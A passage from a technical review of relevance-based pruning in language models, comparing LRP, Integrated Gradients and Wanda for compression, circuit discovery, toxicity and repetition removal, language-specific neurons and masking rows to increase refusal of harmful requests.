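These scores can't rank heads across the encoder, because dividing by each layer's total removes any difference between layers. To remove heads, Voita and colleagues instead multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates:

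$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. This objective doesn't include relevance. The encoder's other weights kept training along with the gates, while the decoder stayed fixed.

With only 10 of the 48 heads left, an English–Russian model lost 0.15 points of BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. A model trained on film subtitles lost 0.25 points with only four heads left.

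Hatefi and colleagues list this work among those that propose LRP for pruning. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026), a paper on removing attention heads, correctly attributes the pruning to the gates. The experiment still gives the relevance scores some indirect support, because the gates tended to keep the positional and grammatical heads, which LRP had also ranked highly. But the remaining heads could adapt, and when few were left, some positional heads began to follow grammatical relations too. The result therefore doesn't show how well the model would have worked if the other heads had simply been switched off.

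### Masking half the weights in every row

Hatefi and colleagues switched parts off without retraining. They computed relevance on 128 web texts of 2,048 tokens each, then, in each row, zeroed the half of the weights with the smallest absolute scores. They repeated this with three different sets of texts and compared the results with those of Wanda and magnitude pruning. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, followed by average accuracy in percent on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks.

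| Selector | TinyLlama | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 7.98 / 48.7 | 5.48 / 59.7 | 6.13 / 63.9 |
| Magnitude | 24.42 / 41.4 | 16.13 / 51.3 | 206.82 / 38.8 |
| Wanda | 11.52 / 45.5 | 6.94 / 55.9 | 9.86 / 57.1 |
| LRP | 11.85 / 44.7 | 7.14 / 54.7 | 9.82 / 55.2 |

Both LRP and Wanda do far better than magnitude, and Wanda is slightly ahead overall. LRP has the lower perplexity on Llama-3-8B, but the difference of 0.04 is smaller than its standard error of 0.05. Wanda's average accuracy is higher on all three models, by 0.8 to 1.9 points. About a third of its accuracy lead on Llama-3-8B comes from one task, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. LRP does slightly better than Wanda on that model on an easy set of school science questions.

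Masking half the weights of Llama-2-7B with Wanda raised perplexity by 27% here and by 25% in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the method. The results are close, so LRP was compared with a working implementation of Wanda.

It's not surprising that the two selectors perform alike, since a comparison within rows discards much of what LRP adds to Wanda (see the previous section).

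LRP is also slower than Wanda, taking about 11 minutes to score 128 texts on TinyLlama compared with about 2 minutes. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because LRP needs 60 GB for one text, more than the 40 GB on each of the GPUs that Hatefi and colleagues used, and the requirement grows with model size. They recommend Wanda for compression when reference texts are scarce, though LRP can outperform it with a much larger reference set, as a later section explains.

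Either method can mask at most about half the weights, and performance drops sharply at 60%. Setting scattered weights to zero doesn't automatically make a model faster, because ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Removing whole rows is more useful in practice because it can make the matrices smaller.

### Masking whole rows across the model

In July 2026, Eswar and colleagues published an audit of selectors. The audit masks whole rows from the bottom or the top of a single ranking for the whole model. The next section covers their use of row masking to make models refuse harmful requests.

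In the audit, Eswar and colleagues compared seven selectors: random scores, magnitude, mean activation, Wanda summed over each row, LRP with the AttnLRP rules, IG, and the combined ranking of LRP and IG. They masked from 5% to 90% of the rows in five models with one to twelve billion parameters. They computed the scores on short Wikipedia texts, which took less than 15 minutes per model on one 80 GB GPU, then measured perplexity on 256 other Wikipedia texts and accuracy on eight tasks.

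In LLaMA-3.1-8B, masking 30% removes about 413,000 rows:

| Selector | LeRF perplexity | MoRF perplexity | Accuracy after LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 10.6 | 10.6 | 0.671 |
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | 0.316 |
| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 0.308 |
| Wanda, summed over rows | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.285 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.299 |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 | 0.292 |
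| IG | 98 | 1,400,000 | 0.383 |
| LRP and IG combined | 66 | 1,540,000 | 0.392 |

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity above that number is worse than random guessing. All the selectors that don't start from the model's output exceed it, even when they mask the rows they rank as least important. LRP and IG clearly use information about the rows that the other selectors miss.

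The same holds for the other models at 30%, although the order of LRP and IG changes. The last column gives the lowest LeRF perplexity among the remaining four selectors.

| Model | Nothing masked | LRP | IG | Combined | Best other selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 288 | 603 | 149 | 93,828 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 599 | 993 | 120 | 48,289 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 830 | 98 | 66 | 139,874 |
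| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 724 | 229 | 187 | 65,913 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 514 | 135 | 141 | 316,743 |

LRP does better than IG on the two smallest models and worse on the three larger ones. The combined ranking is best on four of the five and almost ties with IG on Gemma.

With 5% of the rows masked, LRP does better than IG on three models, and its perplexity stays between 18 and 26 on every model except LLaMA-3.1-8B, where it rises to 71. That is higher than the combined ranking's perplexity with 30% of the rows masked. So even the 5% of rows that LRP ranks lowest include some that are important to this model.

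Gemma is an exception to the pattern at low masking rates. Masking 10% of its rows by Wanda or mean activation leaves perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while LRP raises it to 36 and IG to 57. Rows that make no difference were probably already inactive on text. Gemma 3 also accepts images, and Eswar and colleagues count more linear layers than its language blocks contain, so some of these rows may belong to the image encoder. At 20%, both selectors break the model completely.

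The audit uses the same corpus for scoring and testing, which is a possible concern. Eswar and colleagues repeated the scoring for LLaMA-3.1-8B with general web text. At 30% masking, LeRF perplexity on Wikipedia changed from 830 to 732 for LRP, from 98 to 206 for IG, and from 66 to 85 for the combined ranking, but the order of the three methods stayed the same.

### How much of the model survives

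Even the best mask at 30% seriously damages LLaMA-3.1-8B. With the combined ranking, perplexity rises from 10.6 to 66 and accuracy falls from 0.671 to 0.392. A completely broken model scores about 0.3 on these tasks, because many questions offer only two or four answers, so the masked model keeps only about a quarter of the original's advantage over a broken one.

LRP's accuracy of 0.292 is even lower than random masking's, although its perplexity is nearly a thousand times lower. The difference in accuracy comes from BoolQ, where random masking scores 0.620 and LRP 0.378. A model would get close to these scores by always answering yes or always answering no, so the two broken models may just default to different answers. Without BoolQ, LRP averages 0.279 and random masking 0.272. On another task, supplying the last word of a passage, the model gets 77% right with nothing masked, 9% with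 the combined ranking, and less than 1% with LRP.

Lower masking rates give more usable models. With 10% of the rows masked, LLaMA-3.1-8B scores 0.584 with IG and 0.580 with the combined ranking, but only 0.325 with LRP. LRP does much better on the other four models at this rate. On Qwen3-8B, for example, accuracy falls from 0.649 to 0.553.

A cruder method does less damage than masking by any of these rankings at a similar rate. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) removes 7 of the 32 blocks in LLaMA-3.1-8B, also without retraining, and chooses them by comparing layers with one another. A removed block adds nothing to the residual stream, so removing it has the same effect as masking all its rows. As the audit counts it, this masks 22% of the rows.

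The two studies share four tasks on which the unmasked model scores nearly the same, averaging about 73% in both. The block-removal method averages 59% on these tasks. With 20% of the rows masked, IG averages 55%, the combined ranking 47%, and LRP 34%. So there are better row masks than the ones LRP found, and finding them doesn't require choosing rows one by one.

### Why Wanda works in one study and fails in the other

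Wanda performs slightly better than LRP when Hatefi and colleagues mask half of all weights, but it ruins the model when Eswar and colleagues use it to mask 30% of the rows. The two experiments compare different things and remove different parts of the model.

Wanda's score is the right measure for comparing weights within a row. Removing the weight $W_{ji}$ changes the row's output at token $t$ by $W_{ji}x_{ti}$. The score, $|W_{ji}| \cdot \lVert x_i \rVert_2$, is the square root of the sum of these squared changes, so it is the exact size of the error in the row's output when only that weight is removed. Because the weights in a row all affect the same output, the comparison doesn't depend on how important that output is to the rest of the model.

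Comparing rows requires knowing how much each output matters, and Wanda doesn't measure this, as the small network example showed. It would usually mask a row with an output of 1 before a row with an output of 10, even if the next layer multiplies the first output by 5 and the second by 0.01.

Summing Wanda's scores over a row adds another error. If a row's inputs contribute 8 and −7.9, its output is only 0.1, but the sum of their absolute values is 15.9. Wanda therefore scores a row whose contributions nearly cancel as if its output were large.

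In the audit, these errors produce a ranking that tends to run opposite to those of LRP and IG. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wanda's rank correlation is −0.43 with LRP and −0.58 with IG. According to Eswar and colleagues, Wanda and magnitude assign increasing importance to later layers, while LRP and IG favour early and middle ones. Wanda therefore masks early layers heavily, and every later layer depends on their outputs. Much of LRP's advantage over random masking also seems to come from avoiding these layers. Masking random rows, with the same number in each layer as LRP masks, gives a perplexity of 459, better than LRP's own 830 (discussed in a later section).

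The damage may also be concentrated in a few places. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, Eswar and colleagues looked for groups of rows that a selector wrongly treats as safe to mask, setting the threshold for danger at twice the unmasked perplexity. Out of 32 groups, they found four for Wanda, containing 41% of the rows they checked, one for LRP, containing 1%, and none for IG.

Removing whole rows also damages a model more than removing scattered weights, whichever method selects them. The original Wanda paper shows a milder version of this effect on LLaMA-7B, which has an unmasked perplexity of 5.68. Masking half the weights in each row raises perplexity to 7.26, while masking exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some hardware can exploit, raises it to 11.53. Both patterns mask the same share of weights, but the second leaves less choice over which ones. Row masking leaves even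 less, because it removes thousands of weights together, including any important ones.

In gated feed-forward layers, masking 30% of the rows can silence more than 30% of the neurons. A neuron is silenced if either its row of $W_{\text{up}}$ or its row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ is zero. A selector that masks a random 30% of each matrix silences 51% of the neurons, because only $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ keep both rows. LRP avoids this because the half rule gives the two rows equal scores, so they are adjacent in the ranking. This gives LRP an advantage unrelated to how well it identifies the neurons that matter. The advantage can't be decisive, because random rows from LRP's layers did better without it.

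Methods designed to remove whole neurons avoid the problem by treating the rows as a unit. *NIRVANA* (2025), for example, adds up the scores of a neuron's weights across the three feed-forward matrices and removes those weights together, which also makes the matrices smaller.

None of this counts against Wanda in its intended use. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* points out that Wanda was designed for single weights, and that nobody has systematically studied how to adapt it to whole attention heads. The row version in the audit is a similar adaptation. The two studies also don't separate the effect of comparing rows across the model from the effect of removing whole rows, because both factors change at once. LRP also does much worse in the second setting. Perplexity rises to 1.6 times its original value when Hatefi and colleagues use LRP to mask half the weights of Llama-3-8B, and to 78 times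 its original value when Eswar and colleagues use it to mask 30% of the rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Masking the same share of rows in every matrix would help to separate the two effects.

Wanda can also be improved without a backward pass. Query and key weights matter only through their combined effect, so *QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) adds information about the keys to the scores of query weights, and vice versa. The two matrices can then share one masking budget. Across 15 models with up to 72 billion parameters, this reduces the error in the match between queries and keys by an average of 60% when half of these weights are zero. The effect on perplexity and accuracy varies from model to model, so a more accurate score for one part of a layer doesn't guarantee a better model overall.

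### What the gap measure rewards

Eswar and colleagues score each selector by its gap, the MoRF perplexity minus the LeRF perplexity, which should be large if the selector is right about both ends of its ranking. LRP has the largest gap on LLaMA-3.1-8B, at 8.3 million compared with 1.4 million for IG, but IG is much better at finding rows the model can do without.

LRP scores best entirely because of its MoRF value. Its LeRF perplexity of 830 is only 0.01% of the gap between the two. Even if masking the rows it ranks least relevant had made the model useless, with a perplexity of 100,000, the gap would have shrunk by only about 1%.

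MoRF perplexities this high are hard to interpret. LRP's falls from 8.3 million at 30% masking to 1.4 million at 35%, even though masking more of the most relevant rows should do more damage. At 35%, IG has the larger gap. At high masking rates, LRP, IG and the combined ranking all settle at about 502,000, presumably because so little of the network is still active that the embeddings pass almost straight to the final matrix. A model with a perplexity of 8 million is therefore more confident in its wrong predictions than one at 502,000, not more thoroughly damaged.

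Eswar and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They advise treating the most extreme values, which are too large for the computer to represent, only as signs that the model has collapsed. But the problem starts at much lower values, as soon as perplexity exceeds the size of the vocabulary.

The gap can be misleading. On Qwen3-8B, magnitude has the largest gap, 44 times LRP's, even though masking the rows it ranks least important raises perplexity to 7.4 million. Magnitude has a larger gap than LRP on three of the five models.

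As another check, random scores should have a gap close to zero, because it makes no difference which end of a random ranking is masked. On Gemma-3-12B, their gap is −3 billion, while LRP's is +2.4 million. The noise in the measure is more than a thousand times larger than LRP's gap, so the subtraction can fail to cancel much of the general disruption that masking causes.

Taking logarithms before subtracting helps because the result is the difference in average loss per token. The table compares both measures at a masking rate of 30%, with the gaps given in millions.

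| Selector | LLaMA-3.1-8B, gap | LLaMA-3.1-8B, loss difference | Qwen3-8B, gap | Qwen3-8B, loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.98 | 0.7 | 1,650 | 5.4 |
| Mean activation | 0.79 | 1.9 | 311 | 8.5 |
| Wanda | 0.62 | 1.0 | −9.8 | −0.7 |
| LRP | 8.3 | 9.2 | 37 | 10.9 |
| IG | 1.4 | 9.6 | 27 | 11.7 |
| Combined | 1.5 | 10.1 | 28 | 11.9 |

When selectors are compared by loss difference, LRP, IG and the combined ranking all beat the remaining selectors on all five models. This result supports the audit's main conclusion better than the audit's own measure does. On LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, loss difference also ranks the three in the same order as their LeRF perplexities do.

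Only the LeRF result matters for compression, because compression removes the least important rows. The most important rows are fairly easy to find. Masking the top 5% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's rows ranked by mean activation gives a perplexity of 715,000, slightly more than the 611,000 for LRP. The selectors differ mostly in whether they can find rows that are safe to remove.

### Later comparisons

As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated either experiment with LRP on newer models. The newest models in the audit, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, came out in 2025.

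*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the closest later comparison, tests how well different methods find the parts of a model behind specific tasks, such as choosing a verb form or doing arithmetic. In one set of results, AttnLRP scores higher than Expected Gradients, a variant of IG that uses several baselines, on all eight tasks. A method that learns its mask by optimisation beats AttnLRP on seven of them. Because the tests cover only narrow tasks, they don't show whether LRP has become better at general compression.

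Llama-3-8B has about a thousand attention heads, compared with more than a million rows, so one can mask each head in turn and measure the effect instead of relying on relevance. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for Llama-3 and Mistral and records how much the loss increases. It masks each head's output instead of its queries, keys or values, so that the head's attention pattern stays intact.

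In Llama-3, a few heads have very large effects, mostly in layers 11 to 14 and in the first and last few layers. Most heads in layers 15 to 27 have almost no effect. In Mistral, the important heads are mainly in the first six layers, and the differences among later heads are smaller. Masking the same share of heads in every layer would therefore remove some important heads and keep many unimportant ones.

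## Masking the parts behind one behaviour

Compression removes parts that a model can do without on all kinds of text. Researchers also use relevance scores for narrower purposes, such as finding the weights that a model needs for one grammatical task, or removing neurons that make it repeat itself. For these purposes, the scores have to distinguish the parts behind one behaviour from those that are useful in general, and the tests have to show that masking changed that behaviour and little else.

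### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

Masking experiments can support different claims about a set of components:

- Sufficiency means that the set is enough. A circuit, which is a small part of the model that carries out one task, is sufficient if the model still does the task with everything else masked. For an edit, sufficiency means that masking the set is enough to produce the intended change.
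- Necessity means that the model can't show the behaviour without the set.
- Specificity means that the effect depends on which components are in the set. Masking equally many random components in the same layers shouldn't have the same effect.

If either of two heads can copy a name into the answer, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Even when a part is necessary for a behaviour, masking it may not be a useful edit. For example, masking the whole first layer would stop toxic replies, but it would stop all other coherent replies too. An edit should therefore also be selective, which means that it leaves other behaviours intact.

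### Pointing the scores at one behaviour

The simplest approach is to compute relevance only on texts that show the behaviour. The scores then cover everything that contributes to those predictions, including parts that recognise common words or keep track of word order. This works for finding a circuit, since the task needs those parts too, but not for removing the behaviour, because masking them would damage the model's other abilities.

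For removal, Hatefi and colleagues compute each component's average relevance twice, once on ordinary text and once on prompts that provoke the unwanted behaviour, and subtract:

$$\bar R_c^{\text{diff}} = \bar R_c^{\text{general}} - \bar R_c^{\text{undesired}}$$

The method subtracts each component's undesired relevance from its general relevance and masks the components with the lowest differences first. A neuron with a general relevance of 0.1 and an undesired relevance of 0.9 scores −0.8, so it is an early candidate. A neuron with relevances of 5 and 6 scores −1 and is masked even earlier, although the model relies on it heavily for ordinary text. This happens because the difference compares a component's two relevances without accounting for how large they are.

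The two averages also need to be on the same scale. Relevance grows with the target logit, so if the unwanted prompts produce larger logits than ordinary text, a neuron that contributes the same share in both cases looks responsible for the behaviour.

Changing the target, for example to the difference between two logits, can also remove what two cases have in common. *CRANE* instead keeps each neuron's scores on individual texts and looks at the shape of their distribution.

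The choice of target tokens also matters. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, pruned attention heads in four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The final answer usually appears in the reasoning already, so the model predicts the answer tokens with near certainty and their loss is almost zero. On the two smaller models, with about 12% of the heads removed, choosing heads by their importance to the answer tokens left accuracy 28 and 32 points lower than choosing them by their importance to the reasoning. The results for the two larger models were inconclusive. Mishra measured importance by replacing each head's output with its mean, not by LRP. LRP should have the same problem when its target is a loss, because a confident correct prediction then leaves it almost no relevance to propagate.

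Mishra also tested a contrastive score, which is a head's importance for reasoning minus its importance on matched text without reasoning. The contrastive ranking differed from the plain ranking about as much as it differed between two parts of the data. For neurons, masking the top 1% by a contrastive score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% by plain importance and less than 0.09 for random groups.

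This is a good reason not to use contrastive scores to decide which parts to protect during pruning. It is a weaker reason to avoid them when removing a behaviour, because a smaller effect on the target may be acceptable if other abilities suffer less. The neuron test measures only the damage to reasoning.

### A circuit for indirect objects

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a standard test for methods of finding circuits. The model completes sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary".

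Hatefi and colleagues looked for the IOI circuit in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta whose feed-forward layers have two matrices and no gate. They generated six sets of 128 IOI sentences and scored the components on each set. They then masked components, starting with the least relevant, and tracked accuracy on the task. A selector yields a sparser circuit if it can mask more components before accuracy falls.

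LRP found the sparsest circuits when choosing single weights in the feed-forward layers. Wanda also did well, while plain gradients and neuron activations did clearly worse. Each method used the ranking that suited it best. LRP also did best at choosing whole neurons, though these circuits had to keep a larger share of the components.

These experiments show that the remaining weights are sufficient for the task, but they don't test whether those weights are necessary, which would require masking them and checking that the task fails. They also don't show that the circuit is devoted to IOI, since a set of weights that keeps most of the model's grammar would also do the task. Hatefi and colleagues don't mention measuring accuracy on separate sentences, though new IOI sentences would look much like the old ones because they follow fixed templates.

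Every method did poorly at choosing attention heads. Hatefi and colleagues take this to mean that all the heads in OPT work together on the task. But it could also mean that the scores pick the wrong heads, or that zeroing a head does extra damage by removing the constant part of its output.

Other work makes it less likely that IOI generally needs every head. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) learns its masks by optimisation instead of deriving them from scores. On IOI in Llama models, it pruned attention much more heavily than feed-forward blocks while keeping the output close to the original model's. In Llama-3.2-1B, some of the late heads that survived copy the indirect object's name, and others, called S-inhibition heads, stop them from copying the repeated name. Earlier researchers had found the same roles in GPT-2 by hand. OPT-125M could still be different.

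A score can easily miss heads that work through other heads. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* that a gradient-based method drops the S-inhibition heads when it must produce a very sparse circuit. They therefore use the fast scores only to narrow down the candidates, then learn a mask over those that remain. This kept the S-inhibition heads and took 46% less time than the methods they compared it with. LRP may have a similar weakness. S-inhibition heads act mainly on the queries of later heads, and in the two-token example from the section on attention, AttnLRP gave the query a score only about a fifth as large as the effect of masking it.

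### Relevance patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on a second prompt, instead of zeroing it. In IOI, the second prompt swaps the two names and keeps everything else the same. Patching tests only the effect of what differs between the prompts, so patching a component with the same activation on both has no effect, however active the component is.

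Patching each component separately takes a run of the model for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each activation by its gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied this shortcut to finding circuits. Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the gradient with LRP's propagation coefficient $\rho$:

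$$\hat c(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big)^{\top} \rho_n$$

Here $n(x)$ is the component's activation on prompt $x$. The coefficient is the modified gradient from the section on feed-forward layers. Multiplying it by the activation itself would give ordinary relevance. In the small network from that section, swapping the inputs from 2 and 1 to 1 and 2 raises $h_2$ from 2 to 2.5. Its coefficient is −1, so RelP predicts that patching $h_2$ alone lowers the output by 0.5, which matches the actual drop from 1 to 0.5.

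Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with the measured effects for 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The most extreme of the 24 comparisons is the feed-forward result for GPT-2 Large mentioned earlier, with a correlation of 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for gradients. The table shows the correlations averaged over all eight models.

| Activation patched | Gradient | RelP | Models where RelP is better |
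|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8 of 8 |
| Attention output | 0.82 | 0.91 | 7 of 8 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.48 | 0.93 | 8 of 8 |

The gain is smallest for attention outputs, where gradients already do well. Much of it comes from GPT-2 Large, which rises from 0.461 to 0.965. Without that model, the average rises only from 0.87 to 0.90. On GPT-2 Small, RelP does slightly worse than the gradient, at 0.962 compared with 0.979. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, such as those in CP-LRP and AttnLRP, and they suggest that better rules might help.

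RelP was also much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62. That is still better than the gradient, but the near-perfect agreement on small models may not carry over to the sizes people use in practice.

#### Circuits of sparse features

The same study used RelP to find circuits made of features instead of neurons. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of features and approximates an activation vector as the sum of a few of them. An error term represents whatever the features miss. Features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

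The model was Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, and the task was choosing a verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 300 phrases to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. They replaced everything outside a circuit $C$ with its mean and calculated how much of the behaviour remained:

$$\frac{L(C) - L(\varnothing)}{L(M) - L(\varnothing)}$$

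$L$ measures how strongly the model favours the right verb form, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced by its mean. If $L$ is 0.8 for $M$, 0 for $\varnothing$ and 0.6 for the circuit, the circuit recovers 75% of the behaviour.

About 100 features recovered most of the behaviour, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to recover half of it. With a single backward pass, RelP did about as well as Integrated Gradients with 10 steps, and somewhat better for circuits of neurons.

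Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then did the reverse, replacing the circuit's activations with their means and keeping the rest of the model. Removing a few features sharply reduced performance, while a similar drop required removing hundreds of neurons. Together, the two tests check whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary, using phrases that played no part in the scoring. They don't show whether the same features also serve other behaviours. The test phrases also follow the same templates as the phrases used for scoring, so the tests provide little evidence about verb agreement in free text. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model, so the features are not the whole mechanism.

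### Removing toxic and repetitive replies

Hatefi and colleagues used OPT-125M again in both of their attempts to remove a behaviour. For toxicity, they took 93 prompts that had led the model to give highly toxic replies. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection, and Perspective API, Google's automatic rating service, scored the replies at 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The general reference set was 128 samples of web text.

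Masking the 100 neurons with the lowest difference scores in the first feed-forward matrices, about 0.3% of the total, clearly reduced average toxicity, though the effect varied from prompt to prompt. Perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed. Choosing the neurons with LRP reduced toxicity more than choosing them with Wanda or plain gradients.

For repetition, the researchers used 53 prompts, written by ChatGPT, to which the model gave repetitive replies. They scored each reply by dividing its number of distinct tokens by its total number of tokens. A reply of 50 tokens with 20 distinct ones scores 0.4, and every reply in the set scored below 0.5. Masking about 7,000 weights in the first feed-forward matrices, or 0.03% of them, raised the average score with little change in perplexity. Masking 20 neurons also reduced repetition, but the researchers recommend masking weights.

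Both tests measured the effect of masking on the same prompts used to score the neurons. Only the perplexity check used other text. The experiments therefore show that masking selected neurons can change the replies to 93 known prompts, but not that it makes the model less toxic on other prompts. The number of neurons to mask was also a choice. Masking many more damaged the model, and masking very few changed little.

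Every prompt was chosen because its reply was extreme, so almost any change to the model is likely to make the average reply less extreme. Masking 100 random neurons would show how large this effect is, but the comparison includes only Wanda and gradients. LRP did better than both on the same prompts, which suggests that its scores help identify which neurons to mask.

Fewer repeated tokens aren't always an improvement either. For some of the prompts, such as "Repeat this forever:" and "Echo these words:", a repetitive reply is arguably correct. The ratio also tends to fall as a reply gets longer, because any long text reuses words such as "the".

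The two experiments support the narrow claim that masking a small set of components is enough to change the replies to the prompts used to select them. The stable perplexity is some evidence that the masking is selective, but average perplexity on Wikipedia text can easily miss damage to an ability that such text rarely requires.

### Neurons for one language

*CRANE* focuses more directly on whether neurons are necessary for a language. It defines a neuron set as specific to a language if masking it harms performance in that language more than in others. The experiments tested for such sets in Llama-2-7B for English, Chinese and Vietnamese.

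The method applies AttnLRP to many texts in each language and sums each neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text. This gives a distribution of scores for every neuron in every language. It then calculates the distribution's kurtosis, which is high when most values lie near the mean and a few lie far away:

$$\text{kurtosis}(R_n) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R_n - \mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The method normalises the values within each layer, then selects neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others.

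Kurtosis is an odd choice for this purpose, because it ignores how large the relevance is. Across 100 Vietnamese texts, a neuron with a relevance of 10 on one text and zero on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. A neuron with a relevance of 10 on half of the texts and zero on the other half has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, although its total relevance is fifty times as large. Selecting neurons by kurtosis could therefore miss one that helps steadily with every Vietnamese text.

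The study measured accuracy on a multiple-choice test in each language before and after masking. Its selectivity measure, LangSpec-F1, combines two quantities. One compares the drop in the target language with the largest drop in any other language, and the other is the drop as a share of the original score:

$$P = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}} + \max \Delta_{\text{other}}}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\text{original score}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

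The table compares the Vietnamese and Chinese sets with equally many random neurons.

| Neurons masked | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 | – |
| Vietnamese set | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 | 0.475 |
| Random, same number | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.060 |
| Chinese set | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.078 |
| Random, same number | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 | 0.153 |

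The Vietnamese set is the best case. Masking it lowers accuracy in Vietnamese by 15 points, far more than random masking does. But it also lowers accuracy on MMLU, the English test, from 0.458 to 0.352, almost as much as masking the English set does. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. Masking the Vietnamese set removes all of the model's accuracy above that level in Vietnamese, two thirds of it in Chinese and half of it in English.

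The English set has the same problem. Masking it lowers English accuracy by 11 points and Vietnamese accuracy by 9 points, but Vietnamese loses a larger share of the above-chance accuracy it had before masking.

Masking the Chinese set shows no sign of a selective effect. It lowers Chinese accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 3.0 for random masking, though the difference may be due to chance. It also harms Vietnamese more than twice as much as Chinese. The set's LangSpec-F1 is 0.078, about half the score of random masking, which contradicts the study's claim that *CRANE* beats random masking in every language.

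Masking neurons chosen by an older method, which selects them by how often they activate in each language, hardly changed any of the scores. LRP finds neurons that matter more, and the Vietnamese result passes a simple test of necessity. The random controls also show that it matters which neurons are masked. But the results don't show that the neurons are selective for one language, because masking neurons that all three languages depend on would produce much the same pattern.

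### Installing refusal

After their audit of general selectors, Eswar and colleagues used the same row masking to make four instruction-tuned models refuse harmful requests: LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The requests came from CAST, a dataset that pairs each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one, and covered five domains: hate, crime, adult, medical and legal.

The target is the margin between refusal and compliance logits described earlier. Rows with negative relevance for this margin push the model towards complying, and the method looks for rows that do so mainly when the request is harmful:

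1. Compute each row's relevance on 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.
2. Average the size of its negative relevance separately for the two types of prompt.
3. Convert each average to a percentile rank within its layer.
4. Subtract the harmless rank from the harmful one, and subtract a penalty for rows that matter to general text.
5. Zero the highest-scoring rows.

With $\hat I$ for the ranks and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, the score of row $i$ is

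$$S_i = \hat I_i^{\text{harmful}} - \hat I_i^{\text{harmless}} - \lambda\, \hat I_i^{\text{general}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a row with ranks of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.40 scores 0.45. A row with ranks of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 scores −0.43, so it is not masked even though it strongly promotes compliance. Unlike a plain difference of relevances, this score uses ranks to put the two sets of prompts on the same scale and a penalty to protect rows that are important for ordinary text.

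#### Refusal rates and controls

The unmodified LLaMA-3.1-8B refused between 2% (legal) and 49% (hate) of harmful requests, depending on the domain. Masking the parts chosen by LRP, IG or their combined ranking raised the refusal rate for hate and crime to between 82% and 95%. The models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts, and perplexity rose by only 2 to 4.

To test specificity, Eswar and colleagues built three random masks for each domain, each zeroing as many rows per layer as the LRP mask. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model refused.

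| Domain | Rows masked | LRP mask | Random rows, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 |
| Adult | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 |

The choice of rows within each layer clearly matters here, unlike in the compression experiment, where random rows from the same layers did better than the rows LRP chose. But comparing the LRP mask with random masks overstates the effect of the edit. For hate, the LRP mask is 54 points above the random masks but only 33 points above the unmodified model.

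Unlike the toxicity experiment, this one used separate prompts for scoring and testing, with 500 new harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones in the test. However, the number of masked rows and the strength of the penalty were chosen from 36 combinations to give the highest refusal rate on those same test prompts, so the reported rates are somewhat optimistic. Neighbouring settings scored within 10 to 20 points of the best one, so the choice of settings can't explain the difference from the random masks.

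#### What the edit costs

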